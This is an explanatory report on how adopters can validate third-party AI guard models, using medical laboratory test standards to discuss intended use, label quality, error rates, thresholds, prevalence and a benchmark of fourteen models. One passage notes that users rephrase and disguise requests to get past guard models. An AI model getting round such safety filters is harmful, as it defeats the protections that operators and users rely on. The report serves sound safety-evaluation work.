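# Validation evidence for third-party AI guard models before adoption

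## What guard models are and how laboratories validate a test

A guard model is a classifier that checks an AI system's inputs or outputs, or content that people upload to a website, and flags anything that breaks a safety policy. Companies that run chatbots, forums and image-sharing services use guard models to catch, for example, requests for bomb-making instructions or sexual images on a children's site. Building a good guard model takes thousands of labelled examples, so many organisations adopt one that someone else built. The developer, which builds and releases the model, usually publishes a model card, a document that describes the model's purpose, training data, test results and limits. The adopter, which puts the model into use, often has no other evidence that it works.

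Medical laboratories have a similar problem. A hospital that buys a test kit for an infection did not design the kit or run the manufacturer's trials, but doctors will act on the results. Laboratory medicine has written rules for what the manufacturer must show and what the hospital must check itself. Those rules are a useful starting point for guard models, although they don't fit perfectly.

### Where a guard model sits

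Most guard models work alongside a large language model, an AI system that generates text. An input filter checks the user's prompt before the main model receives it, and an output filter checks the reply before the user sees it. Meta's model card for Llama Guard 4, which project-free-llama reposted on the model-sharing site Hugging Face as *Llama Guard 4 12B*, describes the trade-off. Input filtering stops unsafe content early. Output filtering gives the main model a chance to respond well to a bad request and blocks the reply only if it is unsafe. In some of Meta's internal tests, input filtering reduced safety violations more than output filtering did, but it also raised the refusal rate more.

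An output filter usually needs the prompt as well as the reply, because a reply such as "about two grams" means little without the question. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* tells adopters to supply both. Chatbots show their replies as they generate them, so a filter that waits for the complete reply acts after the user has already seen it. Alibaba's *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one variant that judges complete text and another that checks each token (a word or piece of a word) as it appears.

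Other guard models are used outside chatbots. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) gives the examples of a gaming forum that wants to find posts about cheating and a review site that wants to find fake reviews. Guard models also work offline, where speed matters less. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) describes developers using them to clean training data and search logs for problems. A model that does well in one of these settings may do badly in another. Google's *ShieldGemma* (2024) notes that older moderation tools suit text that people write on the web, which differs a good deal from prompts and machine-written replies.

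### Verdicts, scores and policies

The simplest output is a verdict. Llama Guard 4 prints "safe" or "unsafe", and after "unsafe" it lists codes for the categories violated, such as S9 for indiscriminate weapons. Qwen3Guard has a third verdict, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context.

Some models return a number instead. Mistral's technical report, *Shieldstral* (2026), explains how its guard model produces one. The adopter asks a yes-or-no question about a piece of content, and the model computes a raw value for each of the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no. The score is then

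s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

which always lies between 0 and 1. By default the model flags anything above a threshold of 0.5. An adopter who can see the score can move that threshold, accepting more false alarms in exchange for fewer misses or the reverse. An adopter who sees only verdicts has no such control.

Whether a guard model returns a score sometimes depends on the software used to run it. Mozilla.ai publishes software for running many guard models through one interface, and its documentation page *Llama Guard* says that its version of Llama Guard 3 returns no score. But the card text on Microsoft Azure's *Llama Guard 3 8B* page explains how to get one from the probability that the model assigns to the first token of its answer. Even when the software returns a number, it may not be a graded score. According to Mozilla.ai's *Qwen3Guard* page, the software converts that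 model's three verdicts into 0, 0.5 and 1, which gives an adopter almost no choice of threshold.

Guard models also differ in where their definition of harm comes from. Many have a fixed harm taxonomy, a list of categories learned in training. Llama Guard 4 has 14 categories and Qwen3Guard has nine. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier of this type infers the policy from examples that people labelled, without being given the written policy, so changing the policy requires new labels and new training. Other models take the adopter's own policy as input each time they run. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard takes a written policy together with the content and returns a decision with its reasoning. *AdaGuard* (2026) describes a model that accepts a list of policies and gives a separate verdict on each.

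This flexibility has drawbacks. OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that its reasoning takes time and computing power. *LPG* (2026) measured two guard models that reason step by step and found them more than ten times slower than the alternatives. Several models now come with built-in categories that adopters can change. The one in *SingGuard* (2026) has a taxonomy of more than 80 risk types, which the adopter can narrow, extend or replace, and Meta lets adopters rewrite Llama Guard's category descriptions. In both cases an adopter can easily end up running a policy that the developer never tested.

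### Who releases them

Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral and Alibaba have all released guard models with downloadable weights. So have companies in other industries, such as the gaming platform Roblox, which introduced Roblox Guard 1.0 in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* (2025). Anyone with an account can post a model on Hugging Face, so the site also carries models from much less familiar developers. A model's popularity doesn't indicate how much evidence supports it. Falconsai's *nsfw_image_detection*, which sorts images into "normal" and "nsfw" (not safe for work), had more than six million downloads in one month in mid-2026, but its model card reports only one accuracy figure, 98%. Its developer, Falcons AI, is a company in the United Arab Emirates, according to Middle East AI News' *UAE AI model tops 50 million monthly downloads*.

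### Counting the errors

A single figure can't describe how well a yes-or-no test performs, because the test can go wrong in two ways. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes the typical trade-off. A guard model that relies on keywords catches many unsafe prompts but also blocks innocent questions on related subjects, while a more permissive model allows those questions but misses more unsafe prompts.

Suppose an adopter runs a guard model on 1,000 prompts, of which 100 are harmful. Four outcomes are possible.

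| | Harmful prompts | Harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 true positives | 45 false positives |
| Passed | 20 false negatives | 855 true negatives |

Sensitivity, which machine-learning papers call recall, is the share of harmful items that the model flags: 80 out of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of harmless items that it passes, here 855 out of 900, or 95%. Many papers report the false-positive rate instead, which is one minus specificity. Precision, or positive predictive value in medicine, is the share of flagged items that really are harmful: 80 out of 125, or 64%. F1 combines precision and sensitivity in one number, their harmonic mean:

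F1 = 2 × 0.64 × 0.80 / (0.64 + 0.80) = 0.71

Accuracy, the share of all items that the model gets right, is 93.5% here, but a model that flagged nothing would still score 90%.

A weakness of F1, the usual headline figure for guard models, is that it depends on prevalence, the share of harmful items in the traffic. If sensitivity and specificity stay the same but the 100 harmful prompts are among 10,000, false alarms rise from 45 to 495, precision falls to 14% and F1 falls to 0.24. Westgard and Westgard (2021) similarly argue in *Validation of Performance of Qualitative Tests* that sensitivity and specificity are the primary characteristics of a medical test, but that prevalence determines how useful a result is.

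### How laboratories treat a yes-or-no test

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute (CLSI), a non-profit that writes standards for medical laboratories, covers these tests in its EP12 guideline. The third edition, Budd and De Vore's *Evaluation of Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Performance* (2023), replaced one from 2008, and the US Food and Drug Administration recognises it as a way to meet a regulatory requirement. It applies to tests with exactly two possible results, which according to CLSI range from home COVID-19 kits to gene sequencing for a specific cancer. It does not cover tests with three or more categories, so anyone adopting Qwen3Guard would have to decide whether its "controversial" label counts as a flag before using EP12's methods.

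Under EP12, the developer validates a test through studies that establish how it performs for a stated use. The laboratory that adopts the test then verifies it through a smaller study that checks whether the developer's claims hold on the laboratory's own premises. CLSI's *Verification of Performance of a Qualitative, Binary Output Examination Implementation Guide* calls for verification before the laboratory reports any patient's result. The laboratory first reads the package insert, the leaflet that comes with the kit, to learn what the developer claims and under what conditions the developer validated the test. It uses this information to set its acceptance criteria before running any samples. EP12 also counts a laboratory that makes its own test as a developer. By the same logic, an organisation that retrains someone else's guard model on its own data becomes a developer and takes on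 a developer's duties.

Under the guide, if a laboratory modifies the test in any way, even by using a type of sample that the package insert doesn't list, verification is no longer enough and the new use needs validation. Adopters of guard models often make comparable changes. Meta did not design Llama Guard 4 to classify images on their own, and it optimised the model for English when text accompanies an image. Using it to screen uploaded photographs is therefore like running a laboratory test on an unlisted sample type.

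Models that read the adopter's policy are harder to validate. Taken literally, the rule makes each new policy a new test, and no developer can validate a model on policies that adopters haven't written yet. But a developer can measure how well the model handles unfamiliar policies in general. Mistral built a taxonomy of 52 narrow categories for this purpose, separate from the one it used in training, and reports an F1 of 91.3% on it. This is good evidence that Shieldstral can tell similar policies apart, but weaker evidence of how it will perform on any particular adopter's policy, especially because a language model wrote the test items.

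Westgard and Westgard, working from the 2008 edition, also distinguish yes-or-no tests that have an internal continuous response from those that give only the final result. A test of the first kind measures a signal and turns it into positive or negative at a cutoff. The laboratory can therefore use some of the methods it uses for numerical tests, and it can move the cutoff. The same is true of a guard model with a visible score. If a laboratory test or guard model gives only a verdict, evaluators need to run it repeatedly and count how often the result is positive.

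The main laboratory studies each have a counterpart for guard models.

| Study | In the laboratory | For a guard model |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | State the condition, specimen type, patients and decision | State the harms, content type, users and what happens to a flagged item |
| Agreement with a reference | Compare results with a trusted test or the patient's diagnosis | Compare flags with labels from people applying the stated policy |
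| Cutoff interval and detection limit | Find the concentrations that give 5% and 95% positive results (C5 and C95), and the weakest signal the test reliably detects | Find how explicit a violation must be before the model reliably flags it |
| Interference | Check whether other substances in the specimen change the result | Change spelling, format or language while the harm stays the same |
| Cross-reactivity | Test specimens containing something similar to the target, such as antibodies to a related virus | Test harmless content that resembles a violation, such as a question about bomb disposal |
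| External validation | Test specimens from sites that took no part in development | Test data from sources that took no part in development |

Guard models badly need external validation because they learn from examples, and test items that resemble those examples make a model look better than it is. EP12's abstract does not list external validation among its topics.

### Where the comparison fails

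A laboratory can dilute a specimen to known concentrations of virus, plot the share of positive results at each one, and find the concentration at which the test becomes reliable. Harm has no comparable unit. A tester can make a request vaguer step by step, but whether step four is twice as harmful as step two is a matter of opinion. Qwen3Guard has a middle category, "controversial", but the Qwen team created it by training strict and lenient versions of a classifier and applying the label wherever the two disagreed. The category therefore marks disagreement about where to draw the line, not a small amount of harm.

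The second, more fundamental difficulty is that the right answer for a guard model depends on the policy, whereas a patient is pregnant or not whichever hospital runs the test. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) gives the example of content that suits a cybersecurity research tool but would do harm on a mental-health platform. The effect on test scores can be large. The Qwen team ran its largest Qwen3Guard model on public test sets twice, counting "controversial" as unsafe the first time and as safe the second. The change raised F1 from 68.9 to 82.8 on the ToxicChat set and lowered it from 91.4 to 76.0 on Aegis. The model was the same both times, but the two settings differed in how closely they matched the views of the people who had labelled each set. Meta's card leaves out comparisons with competing models on the grounds that their policies differ too much from Meta's own.

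*PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tested models on the same images under different policies and found that many could spot risky content but did not consistently revise their decisions when the rules changed. Laboratories have no standard study for this failure because the definition of an infection doesn't vary between customers.

Finally, people try to defeat guard models, a problem laboratories rarely face outside drug screening. Users who want forbidden output rephrase and disguise their requests until something gets through, and then they tell others. Meta warns in its model card that such attacks could bypass Llama Guard 4 or alter its behaviour. A sensitivity of 80% on a fixed set of prompts is therefore an estimate for users who aren't trying to get past the filter, and sensitivity could be far lower for those who are.

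## Stating the intended use and checking the labels

An adopter can learn little from a guard model's error rates without knowing what the model is for and who decided which test items were harmful. Medicine has reporting rules for both. *STARD 2015* (Standards for Reporting Diagnostic Accuracy; Bossuyt, Reitsma and colleagues, 2015) lists 30 items that every study of a medical test's accuracy should report. One is the test's intended use and role, such as a first screen or a replacement for an older test. Researchers need this because a test's sensitivity and specificity change with the patients, the tests those patients have already had, and the standard used to decide who has the disease.

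### Writing an intended-use statement

NVIDIA (2025) describes a guard model that it adapted from Meta's Llama 3.1 as "intended for developers and researchers building LLMs". This identifies the customers but not what the model detects or in what material, so no test result could show the model to be unfit for that use. NVIDIA's page for Meta's Llama Guard 4 has a better use statement, which covers filtering inputs and outputs, in text and images, and is followed by a list of hazard categories. It still doesn't specify which languages the model covers, who writes the prompts or what happens after the model flags content.

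Suppose a company runs a homework chatbot for secondary schools. A usable statement might read:

> The guard model checks prompts that pupils aged 13 to 17 type into a homework chatbot in English or Spanish. It flags self-harm, sexual content, requests for instructions on making weapons, and bullying of a named person. A self-harm flag sends the conversation to a trained member of staff. Any other flag blocks the prompt. The model does not check the chatbot's replies, uploaded images or prompts from teachers.

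The ages and languages in the intended use determine whose prompts the company should collect, and the categories determine what labellers look for. The action taken when the guard flags a prompt determines which errors matter most. A false alarm sent to a member of staff takes a few minutes to review, but one that blocks a history question about the Holocaust leaves a pupil without an answer.

Test labels can also record the action to take. Labellers for *Guarding with Judgment* (2026) chose whether to allow, warn, send to review or refuse, and two people independently picked the same action for 85.5% of 27,819 items. When both chose either warning or review, they picked the same one 91% of the time. People can evidently make these distinctions fairly consistently, so a developer whose customers use flags in several ways need not test only "safe" against "unsafe".

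The intended use also limits which results count as evidence. The FDA's *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) recommends reporting results separately for people outside the intended use population, and using the word "specificity" only for people inside it. By that rule, if a guard model passes 99% of adults' product reviews, that figure is not its specificity for the homework chatbot.

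### Mapping a policy onto a model's categories

Roblox points out in *Taxonomy-Adaptive Moderation Model with Robust Guardrails for Large Language Models* that harm taxonomies differ even between one company's products. An adopter of a model with fixed categories therefore has to compare its own policy with the model's, rule by rule. Comparing category names isn't enough, because two policies can use the same name for different things.

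The table below does this for the homework chatbot. It uses the category descriptions that Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues (2026) gave Llama Guard 4 when they tested it in *CourtGuard*.

| The school chatbot's rule | Closest category in Llama Guard 4 | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Flag self-harm | S11, self-harm | Partial. S11 is about AI output that encourages or describes self-harm, and a pupil's own cry for help may not count |
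| Block instructions for making weapons | S2, non-violent crimes, and S9, indiscriminate weapons | Good, but split between two codes |
| Block sexual content | S12, sexual content | Good |
| Block bullying of a named person | S10, hate, and S5, defamation | Gap. S10 protects groups and S5 covers false statements, so an insult about a classmate's looks fits neither |
| Allow general health questions | S6, specialised advice | Too broad. S6 rules out professional medical advice, and the model may flag harmless questions near it |
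| No rule | S8, intellectual property, and S13, elections | Surplus. Any flag here is a false alarm |

Nearly all the descriptions cover what an AI model should not produce, but the school wants to check what pupils write. This mismatch affects every row, and the school can only find out how much it matters by testing. The health row resembles an example from Suleymanov and colleagues, in which a healthcare company wants to allow general wellness advice but refuse diagnoses. A model with one fixed category for medical advice may get both wrong.

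The adopter can ignore the codes for categories it doesn't need, provided the model returns category codes. Gaps are harder to handle because a guard model is likely to miss much of what lies outside its documented coverage. To fill them, the adopter needs a second filter, a model that reads written policies, or a rewritten category description, which the adopter then has to validate itself. In each case, the adopter should write test prompts on both sides of the category boundary, such as an insult about a classmate and a complaint about a classmate's behaviour.

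### Who decided what was harmful

To count errors, an evaluator needs a reference standard, which the FDA defines as the best available method for establishing whether the target condition is present. The standard can combine several methods, in which case it includes the rule for combining them. For guard models the standard is usually a set of labels, so an adopter should find out who labelled the items, under which policy, how often the labellers agreed, and how the developer settled disputes.

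The policy includes what the labellers saw. For *BeaverTails* (2023), a widely used dataset of questions and chatbot answers, crowd workers judged each question and answer together, so a harmless question with a harmful answer is labelled "unsafe". An evaluator who uses those labels to test a filter that receives only questions will count a miss when the filter correctly passes the harmless question.

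Raw agreement can overstate how reliable labellers are when most items are harmless. Two people who each mark 90% of items harmless at random would agree on 82% of the items. Cohen's kappa, Fleiss's kappa and Krippendorff's alpha correct for chance agreement. On all three, 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement.

Experts working from detailed rules tend to agree closely with one another. Suleymanov and colleagues had three annotators use a published safety policy to label chatbot replies to attacks, and their kappa was 0.786. *GuardTrace-VL* (2025) used three specialists with at least two years' experience in AI safety, who first labelled 50 samples separately and discussed the differences. Their Fleiss's kappa was 0.74, but it covers only items on which all three had at first chosen different labels, so it presumably measures agreement after discussion, which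 is easier to achieve.

Crowd workers are cheaper, so a developer can afford more labels. In BeaverTails, they agreed 81.68% of the time on whether a question-answer pair was safe. If their mistakes were random and independent, each worker would be wrong about 10% of the time. The larger release averages more than three labels per pair, enough for a vote, but the smaller has only one. Agreement can be much lower when the definition is loose. In *The Structure of Toxic Conversations on Twitter* (2021), crowd workers marked tweets as toxic if they were rude, disrespectful or unreasonable enough to make someone leave a discussion, and alpha was only 0.32. None of these studies gave experts and crowd workers the same items and rules, so the gap may be due as much to the definitions as to the people.

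AI models label a growing number of test sets, and people check a sample of the labels. For *BabelSafe* (2026), a test set in 13 language settings, individual people agreed with the AI labels 88.1% of the time on plain queries but only 72.6% on chatbot responses. When the researchers used the majority view of ten people, agreement on responses rose to 82.7%, so some of the disagreement came from differences between individuals. AI labellers can also favour one label. In *Dialectics of Alignment* (2026), three of the researchers reviewed 76 responses that an AI judge had called unsafe, and marked between 7% and 20% of them as safe. They disagreed with at most 4% of its "safe" labels. If a developer used such a judge to label a test set, a guard model that judged harm more as people do would appear to miss harmful responses.

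*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that any two of the AI models it compared gave conflicting labels to 10–20% of BeaverTails items, so switching to a different AI labeller doesn't establish that the labels are correct.

The human check can also be too limited to be of much use to an adopter. For *Guardian-as-an-Advisor* (2026), two computer science students reviewed 128 items and between them accepted all but one of the labels. A sample of that size can rule out a high overall error rate, but it can't show whether the labels are much worse for one harm category or language than for the rest. Reviewers who see a label and an explanation may also accept an answer they would not have given themselves. *AURA-Eval* (2026) describes a better procedure. Its annotators did not see the AI judge's labels, and the researchers kept each person's label separate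 from the final decision, so anyone can see which answers the annotators disagreed on.

Annotators tend to disagree most about difficult cases. For *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), two annotators labelled posts from the social network Bluesky. They agreed on every post in the safe subset, but disagreed on 120 posts that resembled moderated ones and on 163 that Bluesky had moderated. Most of the disputes were about rudeness, intolerance or threats. A third annotator settled nearly all the disputes. The FDA warns that a study without the difficult cases gives an overly optimistic picture of a test, so developers who drop disputed items may overstate how well a guard model works, even if dropping them looks like careful cleaning.

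### What label errors do to the scores

Even random label errors can make a good guard model look poor, and the effect grows as harmful items become rarer. For example, a guard model with a true sensitivity and specificity of 95% each might be tested on 10,000 items, with 10% of the labels wrong at random.

| | Half the items are harmful | A tenth are harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful items with the label "harmful" | 4,500 | 900 |
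| Harmless items with the label "harmful" | 500 | 900 |
| Flags in the first group (95%) | 4,275 | 855 |
| Flags in the second group (5%) | 25 | 45 |
| Measured sensitivity | 4,300 / 5,000 = 86% | 900 / 1,800 = 50% |

In the second column, half of the items with a "harmful" label are really harmless. The guard model is right to pass them, but each pass counts as a miss. At a prevalence of 1%, measured sensitivity would be 12.5%. The general formula, with prevalence p, label error rate e, true sensitivity Se and true specificity Sp, is

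measured sensitivity = [p(1 − e)Se + (1 − p)e(1 − Sp)] / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e]

Measured specificity falls much less when harm is rare. It is 93.9% in the second column, because harmful items mislabelled as harmless make up a tiny part of the large group labelled harmless.

Label errors are rarely random, and non-random errors can raise a guard model's score instead of lowering it. If the developer trained the model on labels from the same AI judge that labelled the test set, the model may have learned the judge's mistakes, and every shared mistake then counts as a correct answer. An adopter who knows only the labels' overall error rate can't tell whether the errors raise or lower the score overall.

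### When to report percent agreement

Medical evaluators often have to compare a new test with an older, imperfect one. The FDA advises them to calculate sensitivity and specificity as usual but not to use those terms for the results. Positive percent agreement is the share of the older test's positives that are also positive on the new test, and negative percent agreement is the equivalent for negatives. Westgard and Westgard describe the same two measures in laboratory practice, with 95% confidence limits for each.

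In the FDA's worked example, a new test agrees with 40 of the older test's 44 positives, a positive percent agreement of 90.9%. But 51 of the 220 patients have the disease and the new test detects 44 of them, so its sensitivity is 86.3%. On seven patients, both tests give the same wrong result. If the study had included four times as many healthy patients, positive percent agreement would have fallen to 76.8% with no change in either test. The label-error table shows the same mechanism.

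A sound recheck of the labels covers the items on which the guard model and the labels disagree and a random sample of those on which they agree, with a statistical correction for the sampling. Rechecking only the disagreements can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse, so the score can only rise. The FDA calls this practice discrepant resolution and advises against using it to revise results. In its example, overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%, and even a coin toss in place of the recheck would raise it. Suleymanov and colleagues did something similar when they used their own system, CourtGuard, to audit public test sets. The audit changed 14.67% of the labels in BeaverTails and 14.44% of those in ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with chatbots. These changes are useful evidence that the labels contain errors, but the corrected labels would be a poor basis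 for scoring CourtGuard.

Under the FDA's advice, a guard model could have a true sensitivity even though harm has no definitive test like a laboratory culture. A panel of experts may construct a reference standard, as long as it does so independently of the new test's results, ideally in advance, and the developer describes the standard clearly. For a guard model, this would mean a written policy, trained labellers who can't see the model's output, and a rule for disputes that the developer fixed beforehand. Sensitivity would then be measured against that policy. If the labels come from another classifier or an AI judge, "percent agreement" is the accurate term.

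So that readers can judge the result, researchers following STARD should also report why they chose that reference standard, whether they set its cutoffs in advance, whether its assessors knew the test's results, and how they handled unclear results. They should also include the full table of test results against reference results and a measure of precision, such as 95% confidence intervals. Few medical studies meet the whole list. According to *Adherence to the Standards for Reporting of Diagnostic Accuracy (STARD) 2015 Guidelines*, 74 studies of bedside ultrasound reported an average of 19.7 of the 30 items.

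### Fourteen guard models on one test set

The largest of these problems all appear in one recent comparison. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) tested 14 open models on 79,331 English items in eight categories: violence, hate speech, harassment, sexual content, self-harm, profanity, threats and health misinformation. The items came from four public datasets. HarmBench supplied 103 and StrongREJECT supplied 154, all of them requests that a chatbot should refuse. BeaverTails supplied 11,553, and RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of naturally occurring text, supplied the other 67,521. In total, 54.7% of the items were labeled "unsafe".

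The third column below follows from the recall and the area under the ROC curve that Harsh and colleagues report.

| Model | Share of "unsafe" items flagged (recall) | Share of "safe" items passed | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard | 84.0% | 54% | 68.8% |
| Nemotron Safety | 77.3% | 69% | 74.9% |
| WildGuard | 73.8% | 67% | 72.9% |
| MD-Judge | 70.9% | 69% | 73.2% |
| Granite Guardian | 68.8% | 75% | 76.8% |
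| DynaGuard | 66.6% | 76% | 77.2% |
| DuoGuard | 63.6% | 76% | 76.1% |
| EthicalEye | 60.3% | 64% | 67.1% |
| PoliteGuard | 58.7% | 46% | 56.9% |
| GuardReasoner | 51.1% | 78% | 74.0% |
| ShieldGemma | 45.5% | 88% | 82.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 33.3% | 89% | 78.5% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 24.9% | 93% | 80.7% |
| MetaHateBERT | 15.8% | 90% | 65.4% |

Harsh and colleagues rank the models by recall because they consider a missed harmful item worse than a false alarm. They recommend Qwen3Guard and describe Llama Guard 4 and gpt-oss-safeguard as dangerously conservative. They found no significant relation between a model's size and its recall (r = 0.21, p = 0.48), though 14 models are too few to rule one out. On average, the models caught 78% of self-harm items and 43% of threats, but the self-harm figure is based on only 173 items.

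A ranking by recall favours models that flag a lot. Qwen3Guard flagged 46% of the items with a "safe" label. A program that flagged everything would come first with a recall of 100%, and its F1 of 0.71 would beat eight of the 14 models. Whether recall should come first depends on the intended use, but Harsh and colleagues don't specify a product, its users or what happens when an item is flagged. Intended use also explains some of the weak results. PoliteGuard's developer built it to detect impoliteness, and Harsh and colleagues counted "impolite" as "unsafe".

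The labels are a bigger concern. Every safe item and 73% of the unsafe ones come from RealToxicityPrompts, where the labels are scores from Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. Harsh and colleagues labelled an item unsafe if the highest of its seven scores was above 0.5. With a cutoff of 0.3, 90.6% of the whole test set would have been labelled unsafe, and with 0.7 only 24.4%. They justify 0.5 partly by saying that F1 peaks there, but in their own results all five leading models have a higher F1 at 0.4.

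Perspective looks for rude or disrespectful comments and was never meant to be a reference standard for AI safety. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that it ignores context and that its scores don't correspond to any real frequency or severity of harm. Jigsaw also retrained it without version numbers. When other researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts with a later version, the number of toxic prompts fell by 49%. *Why So Toxic?* (2022), a study of chatbots, reports a precision of 0.53 and a recall of 0.64 for Perspective on a sample that three researchers labelled by hand. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the last day of service, after which nobody will be able to repeat the scoring.

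The results by dataset suggest that the low scores partly reflect a difference in definitions. Llama Guard 4 flagged 92% of the unsafe items from HarmBench and 93% from StrongREJECT, but 22% from RealToxicityPrompts. It has no profanity category and flagged 12% of the profanity. Suleymanov and colleagues, using human labels and replies to deliberate attacks, measured a recall of 79% for Llama Guard 4 and 90% for gpt-oss-safeguard. Because the material also differed, labels alone may not explain the gap. gpt-oss-safeguard also caught only 36% of the BeaverTails items, even though they have human labels. However, those labels apply to questions together with their answers, while Harsh and colleagues tested only prompts, which they list as a limitation.

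They also acknowledge that taking all the safe items from one source could bias the results. They explain that the other three datasets contain only harmful content. However, 42.68% of the pairs in the smaller BeaverTails release are labeled "safe". Using those pairs would have given the study some harmless items judged by people rather than Perspective.

Qwen3Guard ranked first because Harsh and colleagues counted its middle verdict, "controversial", as unsafe. If they had counted it as safe, the model would have ranked tenth, with recall of 46.8% instead of 84.0% and precision of 89.1% instead of 68.8%. The share of "safe" items that it flagged would have dropped from 46% to about 7%. The FDA suggests reporting unclear results both ways. Harsh and colleagues give both sets of figures, but their abstract and ranking use only the higher recall. An adopter that sends controversial prompts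 to a reviewer would need the figures that count "controversial" as unsafe to estimate how much harm gets through, and the figures that count it as safe to estimate how many prompts the model will block outright.

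## Measuring accuracy, thresholds and calibration

Even with good labels, a single summary figure can obscure which errors a guard model makes. In *Safety-Flag*, Hu (2026) ran language models as content filters on the same items. OpenAI's gpt-4.1-mini judged 84.7% of the items correctly and Google's Gemma-2-9B judged 82.7% correctly, but gpt-4.1-mini missed 25% of the harmful items and flagged 6% of the harmless ones, while Gemma missed 7.5% and flagged 27%.

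Guard models with similar F1 scores can flag harmless content at very different rates. In *Exstill* (2026), Polyglot-DC2-Guard comes within one F1 point of Qwen3Guard-4B on both prompts and responses, in English and in five other languages. But it flags 9.8% of a set of harmless items, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate.

An adopter needs sensitivity and specificity for each harm category, at a named threshold, with the counts behind them and confidence intervals. For the homework chatbot, with invented figures and a threshold of 0.6, the results might look like this:

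| Category | Harmful prompts flagged | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Harmless prompts flagged | Specificity (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 188 of 200 | 94% (90–97%) | 15 of 3,000 | 99.5% (99.2–99.7%) |
| Weapons | 60 of 60 | 100% (94–100%) | 9 of 3,000 | 99.7% (99.4–99.8%) |
| Bullying | 31 of 40 | 78% (62–88%) | 30 of 3,000 | 99.0% (98.6–99.3%) |

Overall sensitivity is 93%, which hides the poor result for bullying. That result is also the least certain of the three, since it comes from only 40 prompts.

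### How many test items are enough

The intervals in the table come from Wilson's formula. If a model gets a share p of n items right, the ends of the interval are

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

where z is 1.96 for 95% confidence. For a model that detects 95 of 100 harmful items, the interval runs from 88.8% to 97.8%. For one that detects 950 of 1,000, it runs from 93.5% to 96.2%. Ten times as many items make the interval only about three times narrower.

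Even a perfect score on 100 harmful items is compatible with a true miss rate near 3%, because a model with that miss rate has about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of catching all 100. Wilson's upper limit is slightly higher, at 3.7%, because a two-sided interval allows for error in both directions. As a rule of thumb, a test with no misses in n items rules out miss rates above 3/n. A developer who wants to show that a model misses fewer than 1% of weapons requests therefore needs to test it on about 300 of them with no misses, or about 3,000 to show a rate below 0.1%.

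The formula assumes the items are independent. If a developer writes 20 prompts and has a language model reword each one 50 times, the 1,000 results carry less information than results from 1,000 separate prompts would. The interval also accounts only for chance in which items were selected for the test. If labels are wrong or the test prompts don't resemble the adopter's traffic, the true figure can fall well outside the interval.

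*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a good model for presenting results. It gives both error rates in each domain, with counts and 95% Wilson intervals, for an automated evaluator that judges whether attacks on chatbots succeeded. Its labels are less convincing because reviewers rechecked only the 84 responses on which the evaluator and the original labels disagreed. The FDA advises against this practice, which is known as discrepant resolution.

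Counts also show when a large percentage change comes from a small number of errors. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026) describes a version of Llama Guard 3 retrained for users in Taiwan and reports a false-alarm rate 94.9% lower than that of Qwen3Guard in strict mode, which counts "controversial" as unsafe. The test set had 532 harmless prompts, so false alarms fell from 21 to one. TWGuard is clearly better on this test, since the interval for its false-alarm rate is 0.03% to 1.1%, compared with 2.6% to 6.0% for Qwen3Guard. But one more false alarm would have cut the reduction to about 90%.

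### How prevalence changes the value of a flag

The people who handle flagged messages care about positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flags that are correct. If a share π of all messages is harmful, a model with sensitivity Se correctly flags Se × π of the traffic. With specificity Sp, it wrongly flags (1 − Sp) × (1 − π). So

PPV = Se × π / [Se × π + (1 − Sp) × (1 − π)]

Suppose an adopter receives 100,000 messages, of which 1% are harmful, and its guard model has a sensitivity of 84%. The table compares two false-alarm rates. One of them, 46%, is Qwen3Guard's rate in the comparison by Harsh and colleagues. The harmless items in that comparison were unusually provocative, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms.

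| | False-alarm rate of 46% | False-alarm rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful messages flagged | 840 | 840 |
| Harmless messages flagged | 45,540 | 990 |
| Total flags | 46,380 | 1,830 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 1.8% | 46% |

The model misses 160 harmful messages in both cases. On a test set with equal numbers of harmful and harmless items, the model with the 46% false-alarm rate would have a precision of 65%, even though 98% of its flags would be wrong in use. A quick check is to divide sensitivity by the false-alarm rate, which gives the factor by which a flag raises the odds that a message is harmful. At 84% sensitivity, that factor is only 1.8 with a 46% false-alarm rate, compared with 84 with a 1% rate.

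*StepShield* (2026) calculates the share of alerts that are correct for systems that detect misbehaving AI agents, assuming a prevalence of 8.1%. A detector based on a language model had 95.4% recall and a 5.6% false-alarm rate, so about 60% of its alerts were correct. A pattern-matching detector had 86% recall but also flagged 78% of the harmless cases, so only 8.9% of its alerts were correct, barely above the 8.1% expected from flagging cases at random.

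Harmful items are rarer in real traffic than in most test sets. About 7% of the real prompts in ToxicChat are toxic. TWGuard's precision (the share of its flags that are correct) was 99.2% on a test set in which 20% of the prompts were unsafe. If only 1% were unsafe, the same error rates would give a precision of 83%. However, the test produced a single false alarm among 532 prompts, which is too little evidence to predict precision in a service where harm is rare. Given the uncertainty in the false-alarm rate, precision with 1% unsafe prompts could be anywhere from 47% to 97%.

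### Opposite errors in Safety-Flag

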